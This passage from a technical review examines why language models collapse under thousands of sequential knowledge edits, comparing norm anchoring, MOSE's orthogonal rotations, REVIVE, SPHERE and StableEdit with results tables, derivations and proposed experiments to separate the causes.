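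This is a more specific test than penalising all changes, because the method adjusts only length. But it controls the length of both the write at the edited token and the matrix, so the results do not show which matters more. The exact length seems unimportant. When Liu and colleagues varied τ from 4.6 to 6.0 in Llama 3 8B, the overall score after 4,000 edits stayed between 83.0 and 83.9.

They added the method to MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other locate-and-edit methods, PRUNE and RECT, which limit each update in different ways. They defined collapse as the first test at which the overall CounterFact score was 60 or lower:

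| Method | Collapse in Llama 3 8B | With anchoring | Collapse in GPT-J | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 edits | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | None in 20,877 | 17,000 | None in 20,877 |

Anchoring raised average editing success in Llama 3 8B from 51.9% to 89.3%, measured at the point where each original method collapsed. For three of the four methods, this was after only 400 edits. The average covers edits, paraphrases and neighbouring facts. The starting figure is close to guessing because the original methods had just failed, so the difference is likely to be large at this point.

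The table also shows that restraining the norm does not by itself prevent collapse. Anchoring stopped the rapid growth of the matrices, yet Llama 3 8B still collapsed after 1,500 MEMIT edits. Something else must eventually damage the model, possibly interference between edits. AlphaEdit's projection is designed to reduce that interference, which may be why AlphaEdit lasts much longer when combined with anchoring.

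Anchoring doesn't seem to delay collapse just by weakening each edit. Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 edits, each to a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B. MEMIT's success rate was 98.2% with and without anchoring, while AlphaEdit's rose from 98% to 99% with anchoring. Among the quarter of edits that anchoring shortened most, MEMIT's success rate fell only from 100% to 99.2%. These results also suggest that edits don't need growing norms to succeed.

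### Results over about 20,000 edits

Liu and colleagues then compared AlphaEdit with and without anchoring on two full datasets, making one edit at a time. The datasets were CounterFact, with 20,877 edits, and ZsRE, a question-answering dataset with 19,086. ZsRE has the stricter test because the right answer has to be the model's first choice.

| Model and method | CounterFact edit success | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Fluency | ZsRE edit success |
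|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% | 569 | 36.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 555 | 22.3% |
| AlphaEdit with anchoring | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 620 | 93.2% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.1% | 17.6% | 83.7% | 622 | 27.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 62.7% | 54.6% | 54.7% | 509 | 86.1% |
| AlphaEdit with anchoring | 98.7% | 90.7% | 60.8% | 585 | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unedited | 12.6% | 15.3% | 86.2% | 339 | 34.8% |
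| AlphaEdit | 84.6% | 58.4% | 69.0% | 626 | 97.3% |
| AlphaEdit with anchoring | 90.4% | 55.1% | 73.2% | 624 | 96.8% |

In Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, anchoring greatly improved edit success but did much less to protect neighbouring facts. Even with anchoring, Llama 3 8B's score on neighbouring facts fell from 90% to 60%, where guessing scores 50%, so edits still often changed facts they should have left alone.

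Anchoring raised the fluency scores of Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, but these scores are hard to interpret. Unedited Qwen2.5 scored 339, while a version that had failed completely on ZsRE after MEMIT edits scored 525 on CounterFact. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the model that could only produce exclamation marks scored 561, higher than working models. Text that repetitive should be unable to score so high, if the score was computed on the same output.

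General benchmarks give better evidence. Liu and colleagues tracked performance on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, while editing Llama 3 8B with CounterFact. With the original locate-and-edit methods, scores fell to nearly zero, typically within 4,000 edits. AlphaEdit with anchoring kept most scores stable through all 20,877 edits, although its score for recognising paraphrases declined noticeably. It had a similar advantage on GPT-J and Qwen2.5.

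Anchoring also helped ENCORE, which already penalises changes to the matrix. That penalty only delayed collapse on WikiBigEdit, a larger set of real changes to Wikidata, where ENCORE failed after about 25,000 single edits. At 32,541 edits, its average score was 3.8% without anchoring and 63.5% when Liu and colleagues added it.

### When does norm control add little?

In Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit worked almost as well without anchoring. Without it, AlphaEdit did slightly better on paraphrases, fluency and ZsRE edit success, but worse on CounterFact edit success and neighbouring facts. In another test of the same model, AlphaEdit with anchoring scored 72.2% after only 10,000 ZsRE edits, which is difficult to reconcile with the 96.8% reported after 19,086. The paper does not explain the difference.

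Norm control can also reduce performance when the original method has not collapsed. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, Gupta and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.5% for plain MEMIT, 90.4% with a norm penalty, and 93.2% with both the penalty and early stopping. Plain MEMIT's success rate was below 1% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which made about 19,000 ZsRE edits one at a time.

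The number of separate updates may explain much of this contrast. Gupta and colleagues edited 10,000 facts into Llama 3 8B in batches of 10, 100 or 1,000. AlphaEdit's overall CounterFact score rose from 54 to 62 to 78 as the batches got larger, while MEMIT with both early stopping and the norm penalty stayed between 73 and 74. With batches of 1,000, AlphaEdit was also slightly better than the combined method on Llama 2 7B. With ten updates of 1,000 facts, the feedback loop can lengthen later values only nine times, compared with 999 times for batches of ten.

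## Is preserving a matrix's norm enough to keep a model coherent?

Norm-Anchor Scaling holds the norm of an edited matrix near a fixed level. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) keep the norm exactly constant by rotating the matrix's outputs instead of adding to the matrix. Their editor, MOSE, outperformed six others. But a constant norm can't be enough on its own to keep a model coherent, because some edits preserve the norm exactly and still reverse or scramble everything the matrix writes to the residual stream.

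### Why rotation preserves the norm

MOSE replaces a matrix W with RW, where R is orthogonal. This means that RᵀR is the identity matrix, so R can rotate or reflect a vector but can't change its length. The squared Frobenius norm of W equals tr(WᵀW), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, so

‖RW‖² = tr(WᵀRᵀRW) = tr(WᵀW) = ‖W‖²

The same step shows that the condition number stays fixed. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and its condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has singular values 4 and 3, so its condition number is about 1.33. The singular values of W depend only on WᵀW, which R leaves unchanged.

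Xu and colleagues treated both quantities as measures of numerical stability, and found that both rose substantially when ROME and MEMIT edited Llama 3 8B. But the condition number is a poor guide to a matrix's output. For example, if a matrix has singular values 4, 3 and 0.01, reducing the last one to 0.0001 raises the condition number from 400 to 40,000 but changes the output for an input of length 1 by less than 0.01.

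### How MOSE chooses the rotation

MOSE uses the same objective as MEMIT, but minimises it over R instead of over the whole matrix:

λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − T‖²

The columns of K₀ and K₁ are the keys for the old and new facts, and T holds the new values. Placing the two sets of columns side by side, with the first set multiplied by √λ, turns the objective into ‖RA − B‖², where A holds the current outputs and B the desired ones. Since R doesn't change the norm of A,

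‖RA − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RABᵀ)

and only the last term depends on R. A singular value decomposition writes BAᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. The trace then equals tr(ZΣ), with Z = UᵀRV. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity. This gives R = UVᵀ, with no need for a gradual search.

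In the earlier example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) produces an old value of (6, 0), and the edit's target is (8, 6). A rotation can't lengthen the value from 6 to 10. The closest it can get is (4.8, 3.6), which has the target's direction but the old length. Norm-Anchor Scaling gives every new value the same length, while MOSE keeps the original length of each key's output.

Unlike the additive edit, the rotation also moves the output for (0, 1), from (0, 4) to (−2.4, 3.2), because R acts on every output. With thousands of coordinates, R can rotate a single plane and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged, so the side effects can be smaller. But R always preserves the angle between any two outputs, and two inputs that had the same output before the edit will have the same output after it. MOSE therefore generally can't give many facts at once exactly the values they need.

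### Comparison with six other editors

Xu and colleagues compared MOSE with ROME, MEMIT, RECT, PRUNE, AlphaEdit and EMMET. They made 4,000 edits, one at a time, to each of three models. AlphaEdit was the best of the six on every measure, while ROME and MEMIT scored zero throughout. These are the results on CounterFact:

| Model and method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated answers preserved |
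|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 90.2% | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| MOSE | 98.9% | 98.6% | 89.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, AlphaEdit | 84.5% | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| MOSE | 92.5% | 92.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 95.2% | 92.4% | 84.2% |
| MOSE | 99.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |

The paper's headline result is a 12.08% average improvement in editing performance, with no explanation of how the average was calculated. Its tables contain 72 comparisons between MOSE and AlphaEdit, across three models, four sets of edits, three measures, and both single and batched editing. MOSE scores 9.7 percentage points higher on average, which is about 13% of AlphaEdit's average score. The differences range from 0.07 to 21 points.

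The other headline figure is that MOSE retained an average of 95.73% of general abilities. Xu and colleagues tested inference, question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis, but present the results only as charts and do not say which models and edits the average covers.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from rotation. MOSE selects a layer for each fact, then edits that layer and its two neighbours. On Llama 3 8B, editing a predefined layer gave the worst results, editing only the selected layer was better, and editing all three was best. The comparison does not include additive edits to the same three layers, which would isolate the effect of rotation.

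AlphaEdit's score of 90% after 4,000 edits also differs from its result in the Norm-Anchor Scaling experiments, where it had collapsed in the same model by that point. The baseline's strength therefore depends heavily on the set-up. The longest MOSE test covered 10,000 facts in 100 batches.

### Edits that preserve the norm but ruin the output

The simplest counterexample replaces W with −W. This is an orthogonal edit, with R equal to minus the identity, so it preserves both the norm and the condition number. It also reverses every write, and normalisation does not cancel a reversal. The table compares it with other edits to the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4):

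| Edit | Frobenius norm | Condition number | Angle between rows | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.33 | 90° | (3, 0) |
| Reverse every sign | 5 | 1.33 | 90° | (−3, 0) |
| Rotate the outputs by 45° | 5 | 1.33 | 106° | (2.1, 2.1) |
| Rotate the inputs by 90° | 5 | 1.33 | 90° | (0, 4) |
| Multiply by 10 | 50 | 1.33 | 90° | (30, 0) |

Rotating a matrix's inputs means multiplying the matrix on the right, instead of the left, by an orthogonal matrix. This can change the length of the output vector, in this example from 3 to 4.

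A random rotation is a more realistic example for a large model. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a vector and a randomly rotated copy is typically within about 0.016 of zero. A single random rotation therefore turns almost every output by close to 90 degrees, leaving it nearly unrelated to the original. Xu and colleagues repeatedly applied random rotations to a matrix in Llama 3 8B and confirmed that its norm and condition number stayed constant, but they did not test how the model behaved.

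Suppose the residual stream has norm 10 and the MLP normally adds a write of norm 2 at right angles to it. Deleting the write turns the stream 11 degrees from its normal direction, randomly rotating the write turns it about 16 degrees, and reversing the write turns it 23 degrees. By this measure, both norm-preserving edits do more harm than setting the matrix to zero. One such edit might not make a model incoherent, particularly in a late layer, where removing the whole layer often has little effect. But the same edit in every layer almost certainly would.

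Small rotations can also accumulate while the matrix's norm stays the same. Suppose each edit turns an output unrelated to it by 1 degree in a new random direction. After n edits, the expected cosine similarity with the original output is (cos 1°)ⁿ. This corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees after 100 edits, 57 degrees after 4,000 and 87 degrees after 20,000.

An orthogonal edit therefore also has to keep outputs close to their original values, which the first term of MOSE's objective is meant to do. Drift could still build up if that term compares each edit only with the matrix just before it. Xu and colleagues plotted an edited matrix's outputs for edited facts and general prompts after 1,000 edits. RECT had moved the outputs far from their original positions, while MOSE had moved them only slightly. A two-dimensional plot can hide movement in other directions, but the result suggests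 that MOSE succeeds at least partly because it preserves outputs.

### Damage to dominant singular directions

Two edits of the same size can do very different amounts of damage depending on which part of a matrix they change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, propose that models collapse because edits corrupt the directions with the largest singular values. A singular value decomposition splits W into a sum of simple parts:

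W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to inputs along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The dominant parts are those with the largest σᵢ.

Zhang and colleagues first rebuilt MLP matrices in Llama 3 8B from only their largest singular components. Keeping enough components to make up 5% of the sum of the singular values preserved about 62.6% of the model's performance on four language tasks. However, three of the tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing alone could account for much of the score.

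In their next, stronger experiment, they divided the singular directions into ten groups, each accounting for a tenth of the sum of the singular values. They then added random changes of equal Frobenius norm to one group at a time. Changing either of the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while changing any of the bottom three had little effect. The result was similar whether they grouped the changes by input direction or by output direction.

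The output version is particularly useful for separating direction from size. For any given input, a random change in this test alters the write by the same average length in every group. The greater damage from the top groups must therefore come from the direction of the change, rather than the size of the change to the matrix or to its writes.

It is less certain that this kind of damage causes collapse in practice. Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 batches. Performance fell rapidly after the tenth batch, but the overall similarity between the original and edited dominant parts did not drop sharply until about the fifteenth. Individual singular vectors had been rotating gradually, so the damage may have begun before it showed in the overall measure. Still, the order of events does not suggest that a sudden loss of the dominant parts triggered the collapse.

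Norm growth can also change a matrix's dominant directions. If the accumulated updates become much larger than the original matrix, the largest singular values of the sum come from the updates. In one GPT-J matrix, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the Frobenius norm about 199-fold, from 105.5 to 20,947. The sum of the absolute values of the weights rose less than sixfold, so a very small share of the weights must have become enormous.

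Dividing that matrix by 199 would restore its norm exactly, but it would not repair the model. If the updates are at right angles to the original matrix, the rescaled matrix would contain the original at about half a percent of its former strength. Norm growth is harmful here partly because it reflects how much unwanted material the edits have added, which rescaling does not remove.

### Filtering updates with REVIVE

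Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an update that reads from a dominant input direction or writes to a dominant output direction. In the small example, the dominant direction is the second coordinate. The additive edit changes the matrix by the rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the filter keeps only the first. The new value is then (8, 0) instead of (8, 6). Protecting dominant directions can therefore weaken an edit, though large matrices have many more unprotected directions in which to store a fact.

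They added the filter to existing editors and made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. These are the results with MEMIT:

| Model and method | Edit success | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.0% | 9.4% | 89.7% | 635 |
| MEMIT | 62.3% | 55.0% | 48.1% | 522 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6% | 84.6% | 62.2% | 603 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
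| MEMIT | 54.0% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 594 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 97.6% | 87.8% | 66.5% | 616 |

On general language tasks, Llama 3 8B retained an average of 86% of its performance with REVIVE. With MEMIT alone, its performance was near zero after only 3,000 edits.

With REVIVE, the norm of the GPT-J matrix still grew by 55%, from 105.5 to 163.5, and editing performance was good. This is evidence that the norm doesn't have to be preserved exactly. However, REVIVE also prevented the 199-fold increase, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model benefited from the protected directions or from the smaller norm.

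Increasing the protection involves a trade-off. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share of the singular values from 5% to 30% in Llama 3 8B, the score on neighbouring facts rose from 59.7% to 71.9%, but success on paraphrases fell from 86.0% to 67.6%.

### Loss of even spacing among weight vectors

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, explain collapse through the angles between the rows of a matrix. They scale each row to length 1 and calculate the hyperspherical energy

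E = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖ˢ

over all pairs of different rows, where ŵᵢ is the scaled row i and s is a positive constant. The energy is low when the rows point in well-spread directions and high when they cluster. With s = 2, a pair of rows at 90 degrees contributes 0.5 to the sum, and a pair at 10 degrees contributes about 33.

Six editing methods each made 5,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B. Sharp changes in energy coincided with falls in performance, and AlphaEdit, which maintained performance longest, also kept the energy steadiest. This is a correlation, and the matrix norms were probably growing in the same runs.

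They also prove a bound for small edits under idealised inputs:

|ΔV| ≥ (ΔE / K)²

Here ΔV is the change in the outputs for existing knowledge, ΔE is the change in energy, and K depends on the original matrix. A large change in energy therefore guarantees a large change in the outputs. But the outputs can also change a great deal while the energy stays the same. For example, reversing the sign of every entry in the matrix reverses the outputs but leaves the angles between rows, and so the energy, unchanged. The derivation also uses the rows at their full length instead of scaling them to length 1, so it does not separate the effect of the rows' spacing from the effect of their length.

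A matrix's norm and the spacing of its rows can change independently. Multiplying a matrix by 10 changes its norm but not the angles between its rows. The 45-degree rotation of the outputs in the earlier table preserves the norm but changes the angle between two rows from 90 to 106 degrees. MOSE's rotations also preserve the norm, but they do not in general preserve the even spacing that is essential under this theory. MOSE's good results therefore count somewhat against the theory, although small rotations may change the spacing very little.

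Orthogonal fine-tuning, a 2023 method for adapting image generators, rotates a layer's weight vectors together, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Liu, Gu and colleagues cite it as part of the case for preserving spacing. It offers some independent support for training with rotations, but it involves image models and a single round of training, so it is weak evidence on whether a language model can stay coherent through thousands of separate edits.

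Their own editing method, SPHERE, does not rotate anything. It multiplies each update by

P = I − αUUᵀ

The columns of U are the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW, and α controls how much of the update to remove along them. These eigenvectors are the dominant input directions in the singular value decomposition of W, so SPHERE makes nearly the same correction as the input half of REVIVE. The two papers explain collapse differently, and even if the correction works, that doesn't show which explanation is right.

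The method seems to work. After 15,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the model ranked the right answer first for 52.9% of edited facts, compared with 4.4% for AlphaEdit alone. Performance on four general tasks stayed close to the original. But the score on neighbouring facts fell from 18.1% before editing to 5.0%, so the edits affected other facts even though general abilities were stable. Removing part of an update also makes it smaller, so this method too changes both the direction and the size of the update.

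### Badly scaled updates

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a group of editors that can handle much longer sequences of edits. These editors calculate how the output of the edited matrix should change to make the new answer more likely. They then subtract the running average of all such changes and divide by the running standard deviation. Ma and colleagues call this lifelong normalisation. It happens only while the editor is calculating an update and is unrelated to the model's normalisation layers.

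The editor next finds the update Δ that minimises

‖ΔH − T‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

where H holds the inputs for the facts in the batch and T the rescaled changes. The second term penalises large updates. Since the entries of T have roughly the same spread throughout the sequence, a larger matrix should not lead to larger updates, which would break the feedback loop that drives norm growth in MEMIT.

Under several assumptions, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared norm of each update stays below a fixed limit, and that updates for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular. The matrix's norm can still grow indefinitely, because the norm of a sum of perpendicular updates of a fixed size is proportional to the square root of their number.

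The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the average desired change drifts less and less as editing continues. A limit on the size of each update guarantees only that the drift stays bounded. Ma and colleagues support the assumption by showing that their running estimates settle down. But each new batch has a smaller weight in a running average than the last, so the estimates would tend to settle even if the true average kept drifting. Their measurements on Llama 3 8B are better evidence. Updates from their own editor, StableEdit, got smaller over time, while AlphaEdit's grew steadily.

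After 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, drawn from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, StableEdit's success rate was 97.9%, compared with 6.4% for AlphaEdit. StableEdit's rate was still 72.4% after 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit. Edits in the second half of a sequence also worked better when the editor had already made those in the first half. That improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that each change to a matrix uses up a limited tolerance for damage.

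Ma and colleagues then removed parts of StableEdit to see which mattered. Warm-up makes a few preliminary edits to initialise the running statistics, and whitening removes correlations between coordinates as well as rescaling them. The results are for 20,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Mistral 7B:

| Version | Edit success | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.9% | 72.6% | 47.4% |
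| No warm-up | 77.0% | 71.1% | 46.8% |
| No whitening | 75.1% | 69.6% | 45.5% |
| No lifelong normalisation | 39.1% | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| Unedited model | 39.1% | 38.2% | 41.6% |

Removing normalisation left the scores within 0.1 points of the unedited model's. Ma and colleagues call this a collapse, but the edits had failed to take effect. This fits their finding that the updates were much smaller without normalisation. The ablation therefore shows that updates can be too small to work, but it does not show that lifelong normalisation prevents damage. The contrast with AlphaEdit is more relevant to that question, although the two editors differ in many other ways.

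### How could experiments separate these causes?

All of these methods change more than the norm. REVIVE and SPHERE remove part of each update, which also makes it smaller, and lifelong normalisation changes both the direction and size of updates.

A direct test of REVIVE would be to enlarge each filtered update until it had the same Frobenius norm as the unfiltered one. If the model stayed coherent, the direction of the updates would be the main cause of collapse, and norm growth would be mostly a side effect. If the model collapsed at the usual point, norm growth would itself be a cause. The test would have to stop before the updates outgrew the original matrix, because they would then form new dominant directions.

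The same approach could test the spacing theory. Rotating the inputs of a matrix preserves its norm and the angles between its rows, so researchers could increase the rotation gradually and record when the model's loss starts to rise. If the loss rises while both stay constant, neither can be what keeps the model coherent. To test lifelong normalisation, they could replace the running statistics with a single multiplier that gives each update the same norm as before. Any remaining advantage of the full method would come from the direction of its updates.
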